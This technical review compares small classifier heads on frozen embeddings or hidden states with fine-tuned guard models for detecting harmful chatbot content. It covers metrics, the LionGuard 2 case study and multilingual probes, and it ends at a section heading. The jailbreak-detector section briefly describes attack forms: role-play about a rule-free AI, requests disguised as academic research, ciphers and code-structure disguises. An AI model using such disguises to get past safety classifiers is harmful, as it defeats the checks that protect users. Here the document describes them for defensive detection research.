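# Frozen representations with small heads compared with fine-tuned guard models for detecting harmful content

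## Two ways to build a safety classifier

A safety classifier is a program that decides whether text going into or coming out of an AI chatbot is harmful. Operators place one before the chatbot, after it, or both, so that the system can refuse a dangerous request even when the chatbot would have answered it. Since late 2023, the usual choice has been a guard model, a second language model that engineers fine-tune (train further on labelled examples) to judge conversations. A cheaper design has developed alongside it. Engineers leave an existing model's weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged and train a very small classifier, called a head, on the vectors the model computes when it processes a text. These vectors are called a frozen representation.

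Both designs do the same job, which *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) defines as taking a user's prompt, a chatbot's response or the two together and assigning one or more labels from a fixed set, in the simplest case "safe" and "unsafe". *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) separates prompt classification from response classification, because a harmless prompt can get a harmful response. It uses roughly the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that replies "go to the zoo and steal one". A response can also look harmless until someone reads what came before it. Earlier systems that looked at outputs alone were weak against such responses, so *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from the AI company Anthropic, introduces "exchange classifiers", which judge each response within its whole conversation.

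A safety classifier needs a written definition of "harmful", and developers define it differently. Llama Guard's harm policy has six categories, each with a description of what it allows and prohibits. Under suicide and self-harm, for instance, even a supportive reply to a person who expresses an intent to hurt themselves breaks the policy if it doesn't link to health resources. The policy in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) includes copyright violation and politically sensitive topics, which Llama Guard's does not. The same text can therefore be harmful under one policy and acceptable under another, without either classifier making a mistake.

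### From written policy to verdict

Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023, and most later guard models follow its design. The input has four parts: the harm policy as a numbered list of categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, the conversation itself, and a description of the answer's format. The model then writes "safe", or it writes "unsafe" and, on a second line, the codes of the categories violated. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion weights, on prompts and responses that Meta's in-house red team had labelled. They also deleted random categories from the policy in the input, and changed an example's label to "safe" if every category it violated had been deleted. This was meant to make the model judge by the policy in the input rather than by a list it had memorised.

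The other main families differ in their inputs and outputs. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, train one model to give three answers at once: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. They added the refusal label because harm labels cannot show whether a chatbot is overcautious. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), a refusal and a helpful answer are equally harmless. Google's guard, which *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes, checks one harm type per query and answers Yes or No. For an overall verdict, the developers take the highest probability across the harm types. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a middle label, "controversial", for texts on which reasonable policies differ. The team produced that label by training some models to lean strict and others to lean permissive, and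 marking the examples on which they disagreed. An operator can treat controversial texts as unsafe or let them through.

| Guard family | First release | Base model | Weights | Training examples | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | Llama 2 | 7 billion | about 10,500 | safe or unsafe, with category codes |
| WildGuard | 2024 | Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 86,759 | three answers: prompt harm, response harm, refusal |
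| ShieldGemma | 2024 | Gemma 2 | 2, 9 or 27 billion | 10,500 | Yes or No for one harm type |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | Qwen3 | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | over 1.19 million | safe, controversial or unsafe, with category |

Training sets for guard models have grown far faster than the models. Among the guards that *TRACE* (2026) compares, YuFeng-XGuard (2026) has the largest training set, with 2.8 million examples, and the model has at most 8 billion weights. Another branch of guards relies on reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons through a policy that the developer supplies at run time. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it where harms are new or changing, where a developer has too few examples to train a classifier, and where a label with an explanation matters more than speed.

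A guard model does not have to write anything, though. Before a language model produces a token (a word or a piece of one), it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits, and the model converts them into probabilities. Inan and colleagues chose an answer format in which "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens and come first, so an operator can run the model once over the input, look at the probability of the first token and stop. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives the formula, where z stands for a logit:

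p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)]

The probability that a text is unsafe depends only on the gap between the two logits. If the "unsafe" logit is higher by 2, the probability is 0.88; if the two are equal, it is 0.5. The operator flags a text when this probability reaches a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also causes more false alarms. ShieldGemma calculates its probability the same way, using the logits for "Yes" and "No".

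The shortcut depends on the format of the answer. Qwen3Guard begins its output with "Safety:", so its first token is not the verdict, and *OpenGuardrails* concludes that nobody can adjust the model's sensitivity continuously. That seems too strong, because the weights are public and anyone who runs the model can supply the fixed opening and read the probabilities at the next position.

### Hidden states and heads

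A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates each token's vector with information from other tokens, though in chatbots this information comes only from earlier tokens. "Shoot" therefore ends up with a different vector in a sentence about basketball than in one about a robbery. The vectors each layer outputs are called hidden states, or activations.

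Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, write the hidden states of one layer as a table with T rows, one for each token, and d columns. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) uses a Llama model with 8 billion weights, 32 layers and a d of 4,096, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces about 13 million numbers. The chatbot must compute these numbers to compose its reply, and it normally discards them afterwards.

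A head turns some of these numbers into a verdict. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) follows a typical recipe. Its authors run 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, through a language model. They take the hidden states at one layer and average them over the tokens (one pooling rule among several), which leaves a single vector h for each prompt. Then they fit a logistic regression:

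p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is a linear probe. When d is 4,096, training adjusts only the probe's 4,097 numbers. Heads can be much bigger and still be tiny compared with a guard model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* uses a six-layer network with a reported 12.6 million parameters, or 0.16% of the underlying model, and the heads in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, which choose among all tokens and layers, have up to 35 million.

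The two designs reach a verdict in similar ways. In most language models, a token's logit is a weighted sum of the last layer's hidden state, so the difference between the logits for "unsafe" and "safe" is too. A guard model's first-token verdict is therefore effectively a linear probe. The designs differ in how the hidden states are produced. Fine-tuning changes the layers below until a linear boundary separates the hidden states of safe and unsafe text. A head on a frozen model has to find a boundary between hidden states that other training produced, and whether a good enough one exists is an empirical question.

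A guard model like Llama Guard takes the harm policy as part of its input, where the operator can edit it. A linear probe learns the policy only from the labels on its training examples, so changing the policy requires new labels and refitting the probe, although refitting is quick.

Frozen vectors come from two sources. One is a separate model built for search and similarity, which turns a whole text into one vector, called a text embedding. Texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Such a model can be small, and it needs only the text, so it works even when the chatbot belongs to another company and is reachable only over the internet. However, it has to process every text in addition to the chatbot's own processing.

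The other source is the chatbot being protected. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small network to the chatbot's last layer, next to the part that picks the following token. Each time the chatbot produces a token, the network gives a probability that the text so far is unsafe. A separate guard model usually waits for the complete response and then processes all of it again. However, the operator of such a head needs access to the chatbot's internals, and the head fits one particular set of weights. When the developer updates the chatbot, the unchanged head receives different vectors. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* examines this problem.

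### Where "frozen" ends

Many designs fall between a fully fine-tuned guard and a linear probe, and papers use words like "lightweight" for most of them. A design's representation is frozen if the trained part receives exactly the vectors that the original model would have computed, however large the trained part is.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fails the test even though it leaves the original weights in place. It adds to a weight matrix W the product of two thin matrices, and trains only those. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096, which has 16.8 million entries, two matrices of rank 8 have about 65,000. But the model computes with the sum, so the hidden states change, and the result is a fine-tuned guard that was cheap to train. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, build LLaDA-Guard this way from a model with 8 billion weights and 40,000 examples. (Their guard is unusual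 in another respect. It estimates how probable the text itself is under the label "safe" and under the label "unsafe", and the label that explains the text better wins.)

Retraining only the last layer just about counts as using a frozen representation with a small head. Cunningham and colleagues run the guarded model normally up to its final layer, then branch off into a copy of that layer, which they train to complete an added question with "harmful" or "not". The layers below the branch and the chatbot's own final layer stay unchanged, so the developer avoids the side effects of training the chatbot to monitor itself. However, the head is an entire layer of a large language model, with far more capacity than any linear probe.

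Small encoders, which turn text into vectors and generate nothing, cause the most confusion between the two approaches. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*, Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024) start from Sentence-BERT, a method that pools the token vectors of the encoder BERT into one vector for each text. They first fine-tune the encoder's 67 million weights, pulling texts with the same label together and pushing texts with different labels apart. They then compute embeddings and train a small classifier on them, just as in the frozen approach, except that these embeddings already encode the labels. GLiGuard, an encoder with 0.3 billion weights that takes the label names as part of its input, is also fine-tuned. Results from either system are evidence that small models can detect harmful content, but provide little evidence about frozen models.

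### Measuring a classifier

Most published comparisons use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold, or 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that are flagged. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The third measure, the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate (TPR at 1% FPR), is the share of harmful texts the classifier catches when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts.

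When harmful requests are rare, a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate can still produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the classifier has 80% recall at that rate. It catches 80 of the harmful requests but also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so its precision is about 7%. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the same recall, there would be about 100 false alarms and precision would be 44%, though a stricter threshold usually lowers a given classifier's recall.

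Deployed systems have refusal rates in this range. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's earlier classifiers raised refusals on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, or about 380 more refusals in the example, and describes this as a drawback to fix. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the successor system refuses 0.05% of real traffic, or about 50 refusals per 100,000 requests, including justified ones.

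F1 depends heavily on the share of harmful texts in the test set. The classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate would score an F1 of 88% on a benchmark with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, but below 14% on the traffic in the example, where harmful texts are much rarer. AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR do not depend on that share, which is a good reason to prefer them when two papers use different test sets.

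AUROC also gives little weight to the low false-positive rates at which an operator would work. It averages over all false-positive rates, so the range below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the total. Two classifiers with nearly equal AUROC can therefore perform very differently in that range. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues measure the area over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. They found the catch rate at any single false-positive rate too noisy.

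Some classifiers lose most of their recall when held to a low false positive rate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and finds that 99.8% of its scores are either zero or one. The reasoning has already determined the verdict by the time the model reaches the verdict token, so there are almost no intermediate scores for a threshold to separate. At a 1% false positive rate, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall.

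A probe can also keep ranking examples well even when its threshold no longer works. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that its probes' AUROC held up when they were moved to later versions of the same model, but a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another. Anyone who deploys such a probe has to recalibrate its threshold on their own harmless traffic.

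## Choosing a text-embedding model and training heads on it

A head on text embeddings needs only the chatbot's text, so a small team can build one with a rented embedding model and a modest set of labelled examples. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, built LionGuard 2 this way and runs it on AI Guardian, a platform that provides safety checks for government developers' applications. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the final system and several alternatives that were tried and dropped.

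The agency wanted its own classifier because guards trained mostly on standard English misread Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole with Malay, Hokkien and Tamil mixed in. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is Singapore's metro), which local readers recognise as a common way of venting frustration but most guards flag as serious self-harm. An earlier LionGuard put a linear classifier on English-only embeddings, according to GovTech's *LionGuard* model card. The second version also had to cover Chinese, Malay and, as far as possible, Tamil.

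### From harm policy to training set

The harm policy has six categories: hateful content, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct. Four of them have two severity levels. Under hateful content, level 1 covers discriminatory remarks such as negative stereotypes, and level 2 covers hate speech that encourages or justifies harm. The protected traits come from Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines. They include race, religion, age and disability but not sexuality, so the policy treats an attack on someone's sexuality as an insult rather than hateful content.

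Of the 26,207 training texts, 20,333 are comments from Singaporean forums and Reddit. People write to chatbots differently than they do on forums, so the team had GPT-4o mini rewrite comments as requests and kept 2,098 of the results. For example, "Your advice is garbage" became a question about how to scold a colleague for his trash advice. The other 3,776 texts come from public English datasets, mainly WildGuard's.

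Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled all the data. The developers chose them by having six Singlish speakers and six candidate models label the same 50 examples. For each person, they checked whether a model agreed with the other five people at least as well as that person did. These three models did best. Chua and colleagues report that the models' agreement with the human consensus was 0.68 to 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but 50 examples spread over six categories and two severity levels are too few to show much about how well the models label the rarer kinds of harm.

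The developers discarded texts on which the three models disagreed, because this gave better results than a majority vote. They also removed near-duplicates, cut some examples of the most common kinds of harm, and removed safe texts until the set was 87% safe and 13% unsafe.

### Seven outputs from one vector

Tan and colleagues use OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which stays frozen during training, to turn each text into a vector of 3,072 numbers. Two shared trainable layers convert this into a shorter vector, h. Seven heads take h as input. Six of them each predict one category of harm, and the seventh predicts whether the text is safe or unsafe. Together, the shared layers and heads have 0.85 million parameters and take up 3.2 megabytes.

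The category heads are ordinal, meaning that they treat severity as a ranking. Let y be the severity of a text in one category, with 0 for no violation. A category head computes two probabilities:

(p₁, p₂) = σ(W h + b)

p₁ = P(y > 0), p₂ = P(y > 1), with 0 ≤ p₂ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1

W, b and σ have the same roles as in the formula for a linear probe. If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.2, the text very probably breaks the policy, and the chance that it breaks it at exactly level 1 is 0.7. Hate speech is a positive example for both outputs, while a discriminatory remark is a positive example only for the first, so the severe examples also help the network learn the milder boundary. The σ function doesn't keep p₂ below p₁, so the developer has to impose that order separately. An operator can block level 2 everywhere and decide case by case about level 1.

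The safe-or-unsafe head raised overall F1, but it sometimes contradicts the six category heads. On 43,075 texts from five benchmarks, it flagged 4.2% that no category head flagged, and passed 0.7% that at least one category head flagged. On Singlish texts from RabakBench, the team's own benchmark, it flagged 10% that no category head flagged. When only the safe-or-unsafe head flags a text, the operator gets a verdict of "unsafe" with no category to explain it. Tan and colleagues call the mismatch conservative and say it lets no harmful text through, but the 0.7% doesn't support that claim. Using the highest category score as the verdict would remove the contradictions, but they kept the separate head because it scored better.

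### Six embedding models, one head

To choose an embedding model, the team trained the same network on vectors from each of six candidates. The table gives F1 on an internal test set and on RabakBench, which Chua and colleagues built from 1,341 Singlish texts and their translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

| Embedding model | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Internal test | Numbers per text |
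|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 88.1 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 66.6 | 77.0 | 3,072 |
| Cohere multilingual v3.0 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 60.9 | 56.4 | 72.9 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 61.4 | 67.9 | 60.9 | 56.4 | 87.2 | 1,024 |
| Cohere v4.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 | 38.9 | 3.8 | 69.0 | 1,536 |
| BGE-M3 | 51.9 | 65.1 | 60.6 | 51.0 | 63.2 | 1,024 |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed L v2.0 | 44.6 | 55.0 | 45.4 | 41.7 | 64.3 | 1,024 |

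The Qwen3 row probably contains errors. Its Chinese, Malay and Tamil scores are identical to those of Cohere's v3.0, and its internal test score is ten points higher than OpenAI's, even though Tan and colleagues write that OpenAI's model scored highest. The conference version has the same figures.

Even without that row, the Singlish score varied by more than 40 points depending on the embedding model. Standard measures of embedding quality would not have predicted the models' ranking. Snowflake's model scored lowest in Singlish, yet in every language the team tested, it placed English sentences closer to their translations than both Cohere models and BGE-M3 did. Tan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's model did best because its longer vectors keep finer distinctions. But Cohere's v4.0 has longer vectors than its v3.0 and did worse on every test. Tan and colleagues advise developers to rerun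 the comparison on their own data, which seems right because nobody can yet explain the ranking.

It is less certain that the lower-scoring embeddings lack the information. On RabakBench, an F1 of 44.6 means the classifier caught only about 30% of the harmful texts at the standard threshold of 0.5. A head trained on data that is 13% unsafe tends to give low scores, and 76.6% of RabakBench's texts are unsafe. Some of these heads may have ranked the texts reasonably well and only needed a lower threshold, which AUROC would have shown.

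The large share of unsafe texts also makes high scores less impressive. A program that flagged every text in RabakBench would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 76.6% and an F1 of 86.7. OpenAI's embeddings beat that by about one point in Singlish and Chinese, and no other result in the table reaches it. F1 doesn't count safe texts that are correctly let through, so a classifier that scores 80 can still be far more useful than one that blocks everything. But small differences near the top of this benchmark are weak evidence that one classifier is better than another.

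### The pilot against a fine-tuned guard

Before settling on frozen embeddings, the team ran a pilot on about 31,000 Singlish sentences. They trained the small network on OpenAI's embeddings and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a version of Meta's guard model with 8 billion weights, which they fine-tuned with LoRA. On the internal test set, the frozen approach scored 82.9 and Llama Guard scored 82.1. On Singlish RabakBench, Llama Guard scored 89.8 and the frozen approach scored 85.8. Training the small network took 60 seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning Llama Guard took 16 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip.

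The 60 seconds almost certainly excludes the embedding step. The team reports embedding about 250 tokens per second when it sends texts one at a time. At 20 tokens a sentence, embedding the pilot data would take around 40 minutes, though sending texts in batches would shorten that. Developers only need to do this once, and can then retrain the head on the stored vectors as often as they like. Trying ten versions of a harm policy would then take ten minutes, compared with almost a week using the other method.

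On RabakBench, the pilot's fine-tuned guard scored four points higher than the frozen approach. It also beat the score from flagging everything, which the frozen approach just missed. Tan and colleagues read the pilot as showing that fine-tuning a larger model gave no better result, but this holds only for the internal test set. The final LionGuard 2 reached 88.1 with a different, more carefully filtered training set. Published comparisons after the pilot use Llama Guard as Meta released it, so it is unclear how a version fine-tuned on the better data would have done.

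For the pilot's third entry, the team fine-tuned the Snowflake encoder together with its heads. It scored 74.1 on the internal test and 67.3 on RabakBench. The frozen Snowflake model in the table above scored about 10 and 23 points lower, though it was trained on different data. Fine-tuning probably helped this encoder a lot, but it still scored lower than the better embedding model did frozen.

### Results on 17 benchmarks

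The team compared the finished system with six others: OpenAI's moderation service, the safety filters of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, Llama Guard 3 and the 12-billion-weight Llama Guard 4. Thirteen of the 17 test sets are Singaporean. On the Singlish, Chinese and Malay ones LionGuard 2 came first every time, with F1 between 92 and 100 on two hate-speech benchmarks, SGHateCheck and SGToxicGuard. On RabakBench it led the next-best system by 18 points in Singlish and in Chinese but only 4 in Malay. (The main results table in *LionGuard 2* has the Chinese and Malay headings the wrong way round. The encoder comparison gives 87.8 for Chinese and 78.4 for Malay, and Thian, in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*, reports the same order.)

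RabakBench favours LionGuard 2 in several ways. The same three language models labelled the benchmark and LionGuard 2's training data under the same policy, so LionGuard 2 had learned to imitate the labellers that set the benchmark's answers. Both datasets also draw on Singaporean forums. For part of the benchmark, Chua and colleagues had language models write prompts to fool the first LionGuard and four of the six competitors, and kept the ones that worked. LionGuard 2 had an advantage on those prompts because it did not exist yet and so was not a target.

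Newer guard models have closed most of the gap. The next table compares LionGuard 2's scores with those Chua and colleagues report for other guards.

| Classifier | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 66.6 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
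| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 47.3 |
| Flagging every text | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

LionGuard 2 still leads in Singlish, the language of most of its training data. Qwen3Guard, a general multilingual guard, does better in Malay and much better in Tamil.

The four English benchmarks are the fairest test, since LionGuard 2's developers did not build them. LionGuard 2 came first on two, SimpleSafetyTests (100) and SORRY-Bench (73.7), but both contain only unsafe prompts, so they measure recall and not false alarms. On BeaverTails, which also has safe texts, it scored 73.7, behind Amazon's filter at 76.4. On a set of 1,680 texts that OpenAI published for testing moderation systems, Llama Guard 3 led with 82.2, while LionGuard 2 scored 70.5 and beat only its own predecessor. Outside Singaporean text, LionGuard 2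 was therefore an average classifier that took unusually few resources to train.

### Local data, Tamil and typing errors

The training data explains much of this pattern. With the same embedding and network, local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, public English datasets alone gave 45.3, and the two together gave 81.5. Adding more public data often lowered F1. The team tried three other English and multilingual datasets and dropped them, in some cases avoiding a loss of as much as 30% in F1. Developers using a frozen embedding still need to collect relevant examples, although a later section describes heads that learn a new category from very few.

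With this embedding, what the head learned transferred to other languages. The training set contains no Chinese, Malay or Tamil apart from words mixed into Singlish, yet the classifier reached 87.8 on the Chinese part of RabakBench. A multilingual embedding model gives a sentence and its translation similar vectors, so a boundary that separates threats from complaints in Singlish also roughly separates them in Chinese.

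This worked badly for Tamil. LionGuard 2 scored 66.6 on the Tamil part of RabakBench, below Google's filter (73.4) and the first LionGuard (69.1). On the Tamil part of SGToxicGuard, it scored 71.5 and Llama Guard 3 scored 87.6. Training on Singlish comments alone gave 50.9 on Tamil RabakBench, and adding Malay and Tamil translations of those comments by GPT-4o mini lowered the score to 23.1. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translations lost the toxicity or the context. Adding public English texts to the Singlish comments raised the Tamil score by about 16 points, though it barely changed the overall average.

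Native speakers also wrote 391 test cases, many deliberately tricky, such as harmless requests containing dangerous words. LionGuard 2 had the best F1 in Chinese and Malay. In Tamil it classified only 40.7% of the cases correctly. Flagging every Tamil case would have been correct 67% of the time, because two thirds of them were unsafe.

Typing errors hardly affected LionGuard 2. Its F1 fell from 87.1 on the original Singlish texts in RabakBench to 85.6 on five copies of each with random misspellings, punctuation and changes of case. OpenAI's moderation service fell from 64.0 to 52.2, while the first LionGuard improved from 58.4 to 64.2. Perhaps the noise made the first LionGuard flag more texts of every kind, which would raise F1 because three quarters of the texts are unsafe. The same effect could hide extra false alarms in LionGuard 2's result, so the test is better evidence about missed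 harm than about wrongly blocked text.

### Depending on someone else's embedding

A head works only with the embedding model it was trained on. If OpenAI changed or withdrew text-embedding-3-large, GovTech would have to embed its training texts again, retrain the head and repeat the tests. GovTech also has to send every text to an outside company before the head can classify it. An operator that runs its own chatbot could avoid sending texts out by using the chatbot's hidden states instead of OpenAI's embeddings.

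GovTech has already changed supplier. Its *LionGuard* demonstration page offers LionGuard 2.1, which uses Google's Gemini embeddings, and LionGuard 2-lite, which uses EmbeddingGemma, an open model with 300 million weights that anyone can download and run. GovTech's *LionGuard 2* model list gives the lite version's head 259,000 parameters, against 849,000 for the other two models listed. Retraining a head takes little enough compute to make such switches routine, but they could reduce accuracy. In the encoder comparison, the best open model trailed OpenAI's by 27 points in Singlish.

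The embedding step also limits the system's speed. On a single processor, Tan and colleagues measured about 250 tokens per second for the embedding call and 15,000 for the head. They report 300 for the whole system, which can't be right because two steps in sequence can't be faster than the slower one. Their figures for the two steps imply a total of about 246, with the head taking less than 2% of the time. A smaller head would therefore save almost no time, but batching texts or storing the embeddings of repeated ones would help.

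### Jailbreak detectors

Other teams have used the same method to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety training. This task differs from LionGuard 2's because a jailbreak can be recognisable from its form, such as a long role-play about an AI without rules, whatever harm it is meant to cause.

In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (2024), Galinkin and Sablotny of NVIDIA collected 17,085 prompts, including 1,580 jailbreaks, and tried four frozen embedding models with several kinds of classifier. The best combination was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, on 768-dimensional vectors from a Snowflake model. On held-out prompts from the same collection, it had an F1 of 0.83 and a false-positive rate of 0.9%, and it missed 22% of the jailbreaks.

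With the best head for each, all four embeddings, including one with 4,096 numbers per text, scored between 0.82 and 0.83 on that test. They differed more on other test sets. On JailbreakHub, a set of prompts from Reddit, Discord and similar places, the forest on Snowflake vectors scored 0.96 and a forest on one of NVIDIA's own embeddings scored 0.62. On ToxicChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, the NVIDIA embedding was slightly better, at 0.33 against 0.28. Held-out data alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer either embedding.

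The Snowflake forest performed very differently on the two outside datasets. It did better on JailbreakHub than on its own held-out data. Galinkin and Sablotny regard JailbreakHub as the most realistic test, but it and most of their training data come from the same research group's collection of jailbreaks. Some test prompts may well have been in the training set, which would explain the better result. On ToxicChat, the forest missed 81% of the jailbreaks, while PromptGuard, a small encoder that Meta fine-tuned for this task, missed 19% and scored 0.53.

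Galinkin and Sablotny suggest that training a classifier on a frozen embedding works better than fine-tuning the whole encoder, because their detector beat three fine-tuned encoders on two of the three test sets. But those encoders were trained on different data, which may explain the result. They propose a fairer test, which is to train the same encoder on the same prompts, once frozen and once fine-tuned. They also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with a prompt asking it to spot attacks, and it did poorly, but they did not test a fine-tuned guard model such as Llama Guard.

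In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller embedding model, BGE-small, which has 33 million weights and represents each text as 384 numbers. They trained seven kinds of classifier on 13,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data and 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. The test set had 2,568 harmful prompts from three other sources, including 800 in Bengali, and 2,000 harmless ones. The best classifier, a form of boosted decision trees, reached an F1 of 0.955, and plain logistic regression reached 0.942. As with LionGuard 2, most of the performance seems to come from the embedding, and a more elaborate head adds little.

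The high scores are hard to trust. All the harmless training and test prompts come from AlpacaEval, so a classifier could do well by learning to recognise that dataset's style. The numbers also conflict. Ahmed and colleagues report that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027, far below their threshold of 0.25, but a precision of 95.2% implies about 120 false alarms at that threshold. In a separate trial, the classifier missed all 60 prompts from DrAttack, a method that disguises a harmful request as something harmless, such as academic research. The Llama Guard 2 figures in their comparison, 95.2% recall at 255 milliseconds per request, come from earlier publications, so they don't show how the two would compare on the same prompts.

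## Building a classifier on a language model's hidden states

A language model produces a hidden state vector for each token at every layer, so training a head on these vectors means choosing which layers to use, how to combine the vectors across tokens, and how complex to make the head.

### Which layer to read

Probes tend to work best on layers in the middle of the model or slightly later. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) fitted a linear probe to each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B to detect harmful behaviour by AI agents. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the harmful and harmless classes, peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 and fell to 79.0 at the last layer. The usual explanation is that middle layers represent the abstract meaning of a text, and the last layers convert it into a choice of next token. A chatbot needs all its layers to generate replies, but if the model serves only as a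 classifier, its developer can delete the layers above layer 22 and reduce computation by more than a third.

The standard way to find a good layer is cross-validation, which means training a probe at each layer on part of the labelled data and testing it on the rest. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, did this for Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. Their probes look for "high-stakes" conversations, in which the chatbot's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Accuracy rose until layer 30 and then fell slowly. (They used layer 31, because an earlier run had favoured it.)

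The choice of layer often matters little. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) tested probes on nine models with 1.2 billion to 70 billion weights. The average AUROC was 0.933 at the last layer and 0.941 at the best one. Cunningham and colleagues also found in early experiments that linear probes continued to perform well up to the last layer of Anthropic's model. Multilingual detection seems to be more sensitive to the choice of layer.

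### A layer where languages align

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, wanted a head that would recognise a harmful prompt in many languages, including ones missing from its training data. They looked for the layer at which a sentence and its translation have the most similar vectors. At each layer, they averaged the vectors over the tokens of each sentence and computed a "universality score":

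U = average of cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − average of cos(eᵢ, lⱼ), with i ≠ j

Here eᵢ is the vector for an English sentence, lᵢ is the vector for its translation, and lⱼ is the vector for the translation of some other sentence. cos is the cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The second average is needed because a layer can give all sentences similar vectors, whatever they mean. If every pair had a cosine of 0.95, U would be zero.

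U, computed over 53 natural languages, peaked at layer 57 of Llama 3.3 70B. Verma and colleagues then translated 2,800 English prompts into the other 52 languages and 20 ciphers, such as base64. They trained a small neural network on the layer-57 vectors for half of these 73 languages and ciphers. The network correctly classified 84.9% of prompts on seven translated benchmarks. Its accuracy was 81.9% on the languages and ciphers left out of training.

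PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model fine-tuned on 1.91 million examples, scored 66.1% on the same seven benchmarks. However, several of these benchmarks, including AdvBench, contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the same as recall, and a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%. On the two toxicity benchmarks that also contain harmless texts, PolyGuard was ahead by about 1.5 points.

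To test their choice of layer 57, Verma and colleagues retrained the head at three other layers. Average accuracy on four toxicity datasets was 73.4% at layer 57, 68.3% at layer 75, 64.4% at layer 10 and 59.1% at the last layer. A bad layer can greatly reduce accuracy, but none of the alternatives was near the middle of the model, so the test doesn't show that U finds a better layer than cross-validation would. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the same model for their own task. U's practical advantage is that it needs only translated sentences, not harmful examples in each language.

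The rule also works across media. With images and their captions, it selected layer 22 of Molmo-7B, a vision model, and the resulting head classified 88.3% of image prompts correctly. With recordings and their transcripts, it selected layer 21 of an audio model, and accuracy was 93.1%. Heads are less accurate on ciphers, because hidden states contain little useful information about a text the model can't understand. U was much lower for ciphers than for natural languages, and accuracy was 73%, compared with 86%.

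Verma and colleagues also disguised requests as Python lists, stacks and strings. A head trained only on English did no better than chance on these, but reached nearly 100% after training on fewer than five examples. This result may overstate how well the head detects harm. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from a collection of online comments, so the head could have learned to tell the two sources apart.

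### Reading many layers

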